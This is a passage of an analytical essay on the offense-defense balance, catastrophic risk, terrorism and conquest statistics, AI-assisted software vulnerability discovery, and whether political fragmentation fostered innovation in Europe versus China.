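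Political fragmentation is most dangerous in the first world, where even a state that only wants to keep what it has must behave like an aggressor. In the second, a state can respond slowly to a neighbor's buildup because a small increase in its own forces will make up for it. In the third, peaceful states can recognize one another and get some warning of an attack, though they may still be tempted to strike first if attacking is easy enough. Fragmentation is safest in the fourth, because a state can make itself secure without frightening anyone.

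But few weapons are purely defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to protect its advancing army, even though such missiles seem to threaten only an attacker. Banning only offensive weapons is therefore harder than the table suggests.

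### How retaliation can replace defense

Jervis argued that nuclear weapons can put the world in the column of his table where defense has the advantage, even though nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. If a state hides enough missiles in submarines, some will survive any attack and can destroy the attacker. This secure second-strike force removes the reason to attack the state's cities, although it can't physically protect them.

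Second-strike forces have much the same effects as a strong defense. Security is fairly cheap. In 1978, the United States was spending less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Both sides can have such a force at the same time. Neither has to match every increase in the other's arsenal, and neither gains by firing first.

The balance between attack and defense depends on how states deploy their weapons. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If one side fired all its missiles, it would destroy 500 of the enemy's and have none left to face the other 500. If each missile instead carried ten warheads, the attacker could destroy all 1,000 enemy missiles with 200 of its own and have 800 left. Firing first would then be an advantage, even though each side has as many missiles as before.

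When states rely on deterrence, a shield over one country's cities could let it attack others more freely, because it would no longer have to fear retaliation. This was one reason for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses.

A second-strike force has serious weaknesses as a substitute for real defense. It cannot deter a group that has no territory to threaten or people who are willing to die, and it cannot prevent an accident. If deterrence fails, the result may be far worse than the loss of a border province. Two states that deter each other are safer than two that are tempted to strike first, but less safe than two that could block each other's missiles without being able to attack.

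### Cheap attack may lead to conquest

A world where attack is easy might not stay divided for long. Bressler and colleagues modeled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defense has a large advantage, the states can keep the peace with little military spending. As attack gets easier, each state has to spend more to deter the other, until war starts to look better than paying for peace.

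Bressler and colleagues found that states are worst off somewhere in the middle. If attack becomes easier still, wars get shorter, and the winner no longer needs an army to protect itself from the loser. In one version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which has this chance of ending in stalemate:

1 / (*m* + 1)

If defense has a 3:1 advantage, *m* is one third and the chance of stalemate is 75%, so the average war takes four operations. If attack has a 3:1 advantage, the chance of stalemate is 25% and the average war takes about 1.3 operations. Bressler and colleagues compare this with the warring states of Japan, which fought for more than a century until better military organization and new technology let three warlords unite the country. The first emperor of China conquered his rivals in nine years, partly because of better siege technology.

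Easy attack might therefore lead to a world government created by force, which would worry anyone who fears tyranny. Bressler and colleagues prefer that states unite by agreement, and think states are best off when defense is strong enough to keep the peace. Their model leaves out how the winner treats the people it conquers. A quick war is much less attractive if it leads to decades of oppression, or if the weapons that make it quick also kill most of the population.

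Experts disagree about whether easy attack makes war more common. Van Evera argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon thinks easy attack also discourages war, because a ruler who loses may have the capital occupied, which gives even greedy rulers reason to be careful. When defense is strong, a ruler can start a border war with little fear of being overthrown. But if easy attack makes wars rarer and more decisive, that is not very reassuring about existential risk, since one war that nobody survives would be worse than many small ones.

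### Three different balances

Most theories of offense and defense are about one state attacking another. Authors who worry about existential catastrophe also need to know how a small group compares with the society it attacks, and how rulers compare with their own subjects. A technology can help the defender in one of these contests and the attacker in another:

| Technology | State against state | Small group against society | Ruler against subjects |
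|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden missile submarines | Deter attack | Do little to stop a group with no territory | Protect rulers from foreign invasion |
| Fortified borders | Help the defender | Do little to stop a pathogen | Can stop people from leaving |
| Constant surveillance | May give warning of an attack | Helps society stop attackers | Helps rulers find opponents |
| Cheap, simple weapons | Can help people resist an invader | Help attackers | Can help people resist a tyrant |

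In 1945, Orwell suggested that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical and contrasted them with rifles, muskets and longbows. The Libertarian Institute's *George Orwell's Case Against the Atomic Bomb* (2025) takes up this argument and objects that the bomb maximizes the power of the state.

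Orwell's rule has some important exceptions, as he allowed. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had plenty of tanks in 1989 and fell anyway. A tank needs a crew willing to fire on its neighbors, so the loyalty of soldiers can matter more than the price of weapons. If a ruler could rely on machines instead of soldiers, this protection would disappear and Orwell's rule might fit much better.

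Technology that protects states from one another can also protect tyrants. If every state had been unconquerable, foreign armies could not have removed Hitler or Pol Pot. Jervis thought very strong defenses would tend to freeze the existing distribution of things people value, because nobody could change it by force. This is a drawback of relying on defense to make fragmentation safe, though strong defenses would also confine each tyrant to one country.

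Cheap weapons involve a harder trade-off. Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism, but might also have ended the centralized police state. A weapon that lets ordinary people resist a dictator also lets a murderer attack them. Surveillance could stop the murderer, but it would also help the dictator. Someone who wants protection from both therefore has reason to prefer the kind of defenses Buterin recommends.

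### A million people who could do it

A defense that stops nearly every attack can still fail if enough people are able to try. Suppose that a million people know how to carry out a devastating attack, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in any given year. On average, there will be one attempt a year. If defenses stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds within a century is:

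1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Almost all of these people are harmless, and the defense works nearly every time, which is an overwhelming advantage by most standards. But it would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to reduce the chance of a successful attack to 1% per century. If the technology became easier to use and ten million people could carry out the attack, the defense would have to stop 99.999%.

In this calculation, the 63% falls to about 39% if we halve the number of capable people, the share of them who want to attack, or the share of attempts that get through. Bostrom expected much less benefit from reducing the number of people who want destruction, but he was considering weapons whose power might vary by a factor of thousands. Here the weapon's power is fixed, and defenses already stop almost everyone.

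The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack. The calculation also leaves out how much damage a successful attack would do. Societies can survive a bomb in a train station every few years, but the danger is much greater if a single successful attack can cause harm around the world, as one using a pathogen might.

For a spreading attack, the weakest defense can matter more than the average one. Suppose that most states stop 99.9% of attempts, but one state, home to 1% of the capable people, stops only 90%. The expected number of successful attacks each year is:

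0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

About half of the expected successful attacks come from the one weak state. If it matched the others, the chance of a successful attack within a century would fall from about 18% to 10%. This is a good argument for common minimum standards and for helping poorly protected states. It is a weaker argument for world government because, by the same calculation, the states that already stop 99.9% of attempts would gain little from a new ruler.

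### What happens when both sides improve

New technology often makes attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, growth in both sides' capabilities helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their clearest example is a search for software flaws. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each search it independently, and each finds a share *p* of the flaws. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. The attacker finds 100*p* flaws, and the defender has missed a share 1 − *p* of them, so the number that only the attacker knows is:

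100*p*(1 − *p*)

| Share that each side finds | Flaws known only to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools give the attacker more to use. The number of flaws only the attacker has found peaks at 25, when each side finds half. It then falls as tools improve further, because the defender finds most of the flaws the attacker does.

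The same thing can happen in a ground war. In one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples, an army can cross a border at ten places, but it can use at most 100,000 soldiers effectively at each one. The attacker needs a two-to-one advantage at a crossing to break through. If both armies have 100,000 soldiers, the defender must put 10,000 at each crossing, while the attacker can send everyone to one place, lose 20,000 and get 80,000 through. If both armies have 200,000, the attacker can strike at two crossings and get 120,000 through. But if both have 500,000, the defender has 50,000 at every crossing, and nobody gets through.

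Defenders benefit in the end only if they can cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that defenders could do this against missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if a defender fired enough to form a wall. If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile and 10% of the interceptors miss, ten missiles lead to one hit on average and a thousand lead to a hundred, so more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

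The software example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that no new flaws appear and that the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. If an attacker found 90% of the flaws and a slow organization fixed only 30%, the attacker would have 63 to use. The paper also cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to create more products to defend, and more complex ones. If a program grew until it had 1,000 flaws and both sides found 90% of them, the attacker would know of about 90 that the defender had missed, more than at the peak of the original example. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a different kind of model and also finds that exposure grows sharply when AI speeds up only the attackers.

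On the other hand, if both sides used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The average number of flaws left to the attacker also doesn't show how likely it is that any are left. When each side finds 99% of 100 flaws, the attacker is left with one on average, and the chance of having at least one is about 63%. That risk may be acceptable for a photo-sharing website but not for a system that controls nuclear weapons.

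Garfinkel and Dafoe left terrorism and pathogens for later research, so their results are not a reason to expect that defense will eventually win against Bostrom's Type 1 technologies. Nobody knows whether human biology has few enough weak points for medicine to cover them all. The software example is still a reason not to judge a technology by its first few years. A temporary advantage for attackers might justify temporary precautions, but it would be a poor reason to create a permanent world government.

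### Can anyone measure the balance in time?

Critics of the theory say that nobody can measure the balance in advance and that leaders often misjudge it. Before 1914, most European leaders expected a short war because Bismarck's wars had been short, but trenches and machine guns gave defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. European leaders behaved as if they were in his most dangerous world, even though the technology of the time could have supported his safest one.

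Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. After the First World War, Britain and France expected defense to keep its advantage, and Germany overran France in 1940. Experts can disagree even after a war is over. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defense. Later studies raised so many doubts that Jervis declined to give a firm judgment in 1978.

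Bressler and colleagues list several invasions that began with hopes of a quick victory and turned into years of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's of Iran in 1980. These cases show that overconfidence can be disastrous, but not how common it is, because the list leaves out attackers who were right to expect a quick victory.

Glaser and Kaufmann replied that critics exaggerate how hard the balance is to measure. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, recently used indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann's work to study how drones might help defend Taiwan. They concluded that drones could help, but only if Taiwan can buy them at a reasonable cost, keep producing them and adapt its tactics. The balance therefore depends partly on choices that Taiwan has yet to make. The *International AI Safety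 Report 2026* similarly concludes that whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in hacking is uncertain, and depends partly on who gets access to the models, what research receives funding and what standards developers must meet.

Which side has the advantage can also depend on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents that attacked and defended computer systems in a contest. When a defense counted as successful only if the system also kept running, attackers' and defenders' success rates did not differ significantly. This is a reason not to assume that attackers always have the advantage online, but a contest between AI agents is weak evidence about a hospital with old software and no security staff.

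Fearon proposed inferring the balance from how wars unfold. Long wars of attrition between equal opponents suggest that defense has the advantage, while short wars with decisive battles suggest that attack does. This method is sensible for studying past wars, but it can't be applied to a weapon that nobody has used. Applying it to engineered pandemics would require waiting for one to happen, which nobody should want.

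Governments do not always need an exact measurement of the balance. They can be fairly confident that an enemy cannot destroy submarines it cannot find, and they can test how long it takes to produce a new vaccine. The balance still matters when governments misjudge it, because their beliefs about it affect whether they arm or attack. But because they can misjudge it, a strong defense keeps the peace more reliably when everyone can see that it is strong.

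The balance can also change. Jervis quoted a history of European warfare in which fortresses gave defenders a growing advantage from the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, firearms favored attackers from the end of the fifteenth, and defenders regained much of their advantage after about 1660. A world government created because attack was easy might therefore outlast the danger by centuries. Independent states, by contrast, might have only a few years to agree on common rules if a cheap new weapon made their defenses useless.

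## What the record shows about attack and defense

If destruction were steadily getting easier, history should contain some sign of it. In his 2018 reply to Bostrom, Hanson wrote that he had "yet to see anyone show a data series" with such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He noted that people in the technology industry commonly believe small groups can do more and more damage by these means.

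A paper by a former Microsoft executive, quoted on the security news site OODA Loop, gives a very strong version of the belief. It says that a handful of people, "perhaps even a single individual", can now kill millions or even billions. *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, makes the milder argument that a lone attacker can cause more destruction than ever because guns, explosives and malware keep getting more powerful. Both claims are about capability, and Hanson wanted to see what people had actually done.

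### How many people one person can kill

Hanson quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who proposed in 2012 that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. For *Myth of the Lone Villain*, published on The Technium, Kelly asked weapons experts how many people one attacker could kill. They said several hundred, whether the attacker used fire and poison or drones and machine guns. Kelly could not find anyone in history who had killed more people alone.

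Kelly thought the same might hold for groups. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. By his figures, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three per worker. He explained that more powerful weapons take more people to build and run, and that the more helpers a plan to kill needs, the more resistance it meets. He therefore doubted that a rogue scientist could make a deadly pathogen alone.

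These ratios depend on which people are counted. Only a dozen men flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima, though many more built the bomb. One of Hanson's readers made a similar point about the nuclear weapons left in Eastern Europe after the Soviet Union collapsed, noting that a thief doesn't have to pay what a weapon cost to build. Kelly's argument is weakest for pathogens and software, because they may take a large team to create but not to copy.

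Kelly has since updated the essay. He now accepts that superhuman AI might replace the hundreds of helpers a lone villain would need, although he expects society to use the same AI to stop the villain.

The researcher Anders Sandberg ran a different check with an index of how deadly weapons are. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine*, the military historian Trevor Dupuy introduced the idea in 1964, scoring each weapon by its capacity to kill people or disable equipment in a given time. A Napoleonic musket scores 47, a breech-loading rifle of the late 1800s 229, and a Second World War machine gun 17,980. Sandberg found that scores grew faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle had similar scores per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

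Sandberg reported this in a social media post, and there is little published work to compare it with. The Dupuy Institute's *Cost and Lethality* (2019) calls the relation between the two very important, but the military historian who wrote it had never seen an analysis of that relation. Equal lethality per dollar also offers no protection against a well-funded group.

Dupuy's data show that deadlier weapons don't always mean more deaths. The Strategist's *Reader response* (2012) describes how average daily casualty rates in major battles fell as weapons became more lethal. Soldiers adapted, partly by spreading out, which is much harder for the residents of a city.

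### Terrorism since 1968

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* is close to the data series Hanson asked for. Deaths from terrorism peaked at 10,882 in 2015 and fell to 5,582 in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 2007. The 2,944 attacks in 2025 killed fewer than two people each on average. The deadliest killed 120, while the deadliest in 2023 killed more than 1,100. In the West, lone attackers carried out 93% of the fatal attacks of the past five years and were three times as likely to succeed as groups. But all Western attacks in 2025 killed 57 people.

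This fits what Hanson and Kelly expected. But the totals mostly follow wars, since only 1% of the deaths in 2025 were outside countries affected by conflict. They also reflect terrorists' aims and competence. Gwern's *Terrorism Is Not Effective* argues that most terrorists are impulsive, badly prepared and have goals other than killing as many people as possible. If so, the low death tolls show that few capable people attempt mass murder, not that it is difficult. That is less reassuring if AI can supply the capability.

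Averages can also hide the rare attacks that matter most. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Attacks that killed at least ten people roughly followed a power law, on which an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare:

10¹·⁴ ≈ 25

The pattern lasted for forty years and did not depend on the type of weapon. The 11 September attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack, but Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that deadly during the period. The attacks were therefore likely enough that they need not mark a new era of destruction. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, an earlier analysis, however, attributed such attacks to a dramatic increase in destructive power.

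On the same curve, an attack that killed a million people would be about 3,400 times as rare as one that killed 3,000. That isn't much reassurance, because the curve is based mostly on attacks with bombs, guns and fires, which don't spread from one victim to the next.

Individual technologies have helped small groups. *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, from Norway's defense research institute (FFI), attributes the birth of modern terrorism in nineteenth-century Europe partly to dynamite. Colombian armed groups copied drone tactics from the war in Ukraine and carried out 77 drone attacks in 2024 and 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Hanson is right that nobody has shown a general upward trend, but a new weapon can spread quickly even while total deaths fall.

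### Conquest since 1945 and the war in Ukraine

For states, the most encouraging change is the decline of conquest. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro estimated that between 1816 and 1928 an average state had a 1.33% chance each year of losing territory to a conqueror. After 1948 the chance was 0.17%. Over 75 years, a state's chance of escaping conquest altogether would rise from about 37% to 88%:

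0.9867⁷⁵ ≈ 37%, 0.9983⁷⁵ ≈ 88%

The political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare, but states still seize small regions and hope the victim won't go to war over them.

Neither finding proves that defense has become easier. Governments may have stopped attempting conquest because of nuclear weapons, trade, alliances or the belief that it is wrong. Conquest can also fail when attack is easy. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990, but a coalition drove it out the following year. This supports the case for a divided world, since the states that rescued Kuwait had no common government, but such rescues depend on strong states being willing to help.

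Ukraine is better evidence about the battlefield itself. Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022, and in 2023 minefields, trenches and drones stopped a Ukrainian offensive in the south. The Economist's *Wars are hard to win* (2026) describes how sensors in the wars in Ukraine and Iran now let armies see far more of what the enemy is doing, though never all of it. That makes it dangerous to gather a large force in one place.

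Gathering a large force has long been an attacker's main advantage. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, explains this advantage with equations the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed around the First World War. Once armies had machine guns and modern artillery, a force twice as large was four times as powerful, because more soldiers could fire at fewer targets. An attacker that must scatter its troops loses much of that benefit.

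Drones are much more useful to an attacker who wants to destroy something than to one who wants to occupy it. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to hit long-range bombers at several airfields. Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to track Iran's supreme leader as it prepared to kill him. Technology may therefore be making it harder to take a country and easier to damage one from a distance. The first effect would make a world government created by conquest less likely. The second would make it harder for rival states to protect their nuclear forces.

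### Nuclear near misses

Deterrence has prevented nuclear war for eight decades, but several incidents came close to starting one. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert that reached President Yeltsin.

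One can read these incidents as proof that the safeguards worked, or as proof of luck. The number of near misses does not settle the matter. Suppose that there have been ten serious ones, each with an independent 5% chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of surviving all ten would be:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Even if the danger each time had been 26%, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through every time, so the record rules out only very high figures. The true danger could also have been far below 1%, since Petrov's superiors might have recognized the error themselves.

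### Aum Shinrikyo and biological weapons

The best-known attempt by a private group to cause mass death with biological weapons failed. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, plenty of money and some trained scientists. It tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents and apparently killed nobody. In 1995 it released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

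Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members and concluded that the cult had struggled with skills people learn by practice rather than from books. This supports Kelly's view that such weapons are too hard for a small group. But Danzig and colleagues also warned against assuming that the next group would fail, and one failure is weak evidence about groups with better scientists or tools.

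Expert opinion has become more worried as AI has improved. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. If AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030, but tests found that an existing model could already do it. Over a century, the difference is large:

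1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%, 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%. These are guesses about a kind of event that has almost no precedent, and 100,000 deaths is far fewer than the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition of devastation. But if the guesses are roughly right, ordinary regulation could remove most of the added risk without a world government, provided enough countries adopted it.

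### Software flaws in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from software, where AI now helps both attackers and defenders. A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, a way of using the flaw to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both finding flaws and building exploits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. The model was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on a combination of about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

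The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws found at 21 organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving organizations up to $100 million of free use to search their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that several AI tools had already searched. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws would predict this result for a program whose defenders had already found nearly all its flaws.

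Better exploits help attackers most directly, because a defender can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But these exploits can also show defenders which flaws are urgent. Both effects appeared in October 2026 in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers had found several flaws in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits. The team told the PHP Foundation, and the biggest web hosts got the fixes before the public release on 21 October.

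OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*). But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire 2026) dated the first attempted attacks to 17 October. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin 2026) reported millions of attempts, though German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed.

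A few attackers did get through. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes at least six successful attacks counted by one security company and a separate campaign reported by another. In that campaign, a suspected Chinese group identified about 19,000 firewalls, picked 240 as targets and broke into 24, including two that seemed to belong to a network affiliated with the US government. Most of these break-ins happened two or three days after the fix became public.

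Observers disagree about what October showed. Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, treated the month's incidents as a sign that AI had given attackers an edge, while Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. Whittaker credited the secret early fixes but added, "We got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker's reading seems the fairest. Defenders had months to prepare when they avoided a wave of mass break-ins, so their success is little evidence of how they would handle a flaw that attackers find first.

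The case also shows that people can do a lot without a central authority. Researchers, a small foundation and the largest web hosts cooperated voluntarily and mostly kept the secret. But they could not make everyone else install the fix, and many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP. Governments have had trouble protecting even their own systems. In December, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported that American officials believed intruders had used an AI-powered tool against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

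### What survivors cannot see

An unprecedented technology would not show up in any of these records beforehand. A chart of the deadliest bomb dropped each year up to July 1945 would have given no hint of Hiroshima. Physicists could see it coming because they understood fission. Similarly, what biologists know about pathogens is a better guide than past deaths from terrorism to whether biology holds a similar surprise.

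Records of survival are also biased, because only survivors can read them. Imagine 1,000 dangerous worlds, each with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and 1,000 safe ones with a risk of 0.01%. After 80 years, about 450 of the dangerous worlds and 990 of the safe ones would still have people in them. Historians in all of these worlds would see a record of 80 years without extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this kind of bias the "anthropic shadow".

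Philosophers disagree about how much the historians could learn from having survived. If they reasoned that they were equally likely to be in any of the surviving worlds, they would put the chance that theirs was a safe one at:

990 / (990 + 450) ≈ 69%

Others would say that the historians should stay at 50%, since they could not have observed anything except survival.

The bias is much weaker for disasters that leave witnesses. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic had killed a tenth of humanity since 1945, the survivors would know about it. No such disaster has happened, which is real evidence against the highest estimates of danger from the technologies people have had so far.

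## Whether rivalry between states protected innovation in the past

The fear that a united world would stop advancing draws on a common explanation of why Europe overtook China, which is that Europe was divided while China was united. If that explanation is wrong, the case against unification loses some of its best evidence.

### The argument from Hume to Scheidel

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made an early version of the argument in a 1742 essay. Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022) quotes the main passage. Hume thought small states help learning because they limit the spread of authority as well as power. He believed a famous thinker can discourage inquiry as much as a king. But where neighboring states trade and exchange ideas, their "mutual jealousy keeps them from receiving too lightly the law from each other". Hume contrasted this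 with China, where the authority of a single teacher such as Confucius could spread across the whole empire.

The economic historian E. L. Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that competition between European states contributed greatly to the continent's growth. Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) describes a "market for ideas" in which scholars wrote to one another across borders and no ruler could silence them all. In 1638, while Galileo was under house arrest in Italy, a printer in the Dutch city of Leiden published his last great book. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) argues that the Roman Empire's collapse and the fact that it never returned did more for later growth than anything else about the empire.

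On this view, an idea that one ruler banned could survive in another state, and its author could move there. Rulers also copied their neighbors' better guns, banks and tax offices, because those who didn't risked defeat. Refuge requires only a border that people or manuscripts can cross, but this copying also requires rulers who fear falling behind.

### Columbus and the Ming voyages

Christopher Columbus is the usual example. The king of Portugal turned him down in the 1480s, and Columbus's brother sought support in England and France. Spanish experts also advised against the voyage, but Queen Isabella and King Ferdinand agreed to pay for it in 1492.

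China had sent out much larger fleets decades earlier. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions for the Ming dynasty, some of which reached East Africa. Then the court stopped them, and China had no other government that could continue them.

Simple arithmetic shows the advantage of having several patrons. If each ruler has an independent 20% chance of supporting a project, someone with five rulers to ask has this chance of success:

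1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The same arithmetic applies to bad projects. Columbus thought Japan was about 4,400 km west of the Canary Islands, when it is nearly 20,000 km away. The experts who rejected his plan were right about the distance, and he survived because an unknown continent was in the way. If the project were a dangerous weapon, five independent governments would be more likely than one to build it, for the same reason that they were more likely to send Columbus.

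The contrast also leaves out the purpose of the Ming voyages, which was to display the emperor's power and collect tribute. Zheng He mostly followed known trade routes, so when the court ended the voyages it was cutting an expensive display rather than suppressing an invention. The Ming had good reason to spend the money on their northern frontier, where Mongols captured an emperor in 1449. Chinese merchants kept trading overseas, often illegally, and the court relaxed its ban in 1567. It also took a large, unified state to pay for such fleets.

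### Why Europe stayed divided

The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the idea that mountains, forests and a jagged coastline kept any one power from uniting Europe. Critics replied that China is far more mountainous. According to *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* (2010), Jones also thought geometry alone could not explain Europe's states.

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the idea with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC. In each five-year step, states may fight over a border hexagon, especially if the land is productive, and border hexagons may break away from large states. The chance that state *i* takes a hexagon from state *j* is:

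*Y*ᵢ / ((*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ) × (1 + *g*))

*Y* is a state's total farm productivity, and *g* measures how much terrain and climate hinder conquest. In very rugged terrain *g* is about 2, so two equally productive states each win only a sixth of the wars between them, and the other two-thirds end with no conquest.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times, up to the year 1500. They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding the results, which gives 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. China came close to 1 and Europe stayed around 0.2. When they removed all the obstacles to conquest, Europe united, but centuries after China, because its best farmland was more scattered. When they kept the obstacles and made all land equally productive, Europe stayed divided. The two regions united at a similar pace only when the researchers removed the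 obstacles and also made all land equally productive.

The simulation was less accurate elsewhere, predicting several large states in sub-Saharan Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues got more realistic results by adding tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and the use of bird droppings as fertilizer in Peru. These additions are plausible, but the improved results are weaker evidence because the researchers already knew what the answer should be.

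The simulation stops before modern growth and isn't meant to explain it. It does make it less likely that Europe was divided only because it was already growing. But Europe's long coastline also made trade cheaper, so geography could have helped the economy even if political division did nothing.

### The price of division and the danger of collapse

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) examines the drawbacks of both political unity and division. Its model treats a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Outsiders may attack from one end or from both. Each state chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to pay for, and the army gets weaker with distance from the capital. People revolt if too few of them are safe.

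Rivalry is wasteful when there is no outside threat, because two rival states still arm against each other while an empire needs no army. But when there is a threat, the rivals' armies protect at least as much of the continent as an empire's army would. A severe threat from one side favors an empire, because a small frontier state lacks the resources to resist it alone. Threats from both sides favor several states if armies lose strength quickly over distance.

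China's main threat came from the nomads of the northern steppe, whereas Vikings, Magyars, Arabs and others attacked Europe from several directions. Ko and colleagues tested the argument for China using about 2,000 years of records. Each additional nomad attack in a decade was associated with a slightly lower chance that China was united in that decade, but with a chance 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points higher in the long run. They lacked comparable data for Europe, so they relied on historical accounts.

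The model also predicts lighter taxes in an empire. In 1750 the average European paid taxes worth 58 grams of silver, and the average person in China paid about 12. Fewer wars and lower taxes helped China's population grow faster in good times.

When a Chinese dynasty fell, however, the whole country could fall with it. According to rough figures used by Ko and colleagues, five wars in China each killed more than five million people before 1750, compared with two in Europe. China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million, during the Mongol conquest. These losses illustrate, within a single country, Bostrom's worry about putting all the eggs in one basket.

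Ko and colleagues conjecture that these collapses slowed innovation. Before people could store knowledge cheaply, much of it existed only in the heads of craftsmen and scholars, so it grew slowly and could disappear quickly. Suppose that one economy grows by 0.1% a year without interruption, while another grows by 0.2% but loses a third of its output once in 300 years:

1.001³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.35, ⅔ × 1.002³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.21

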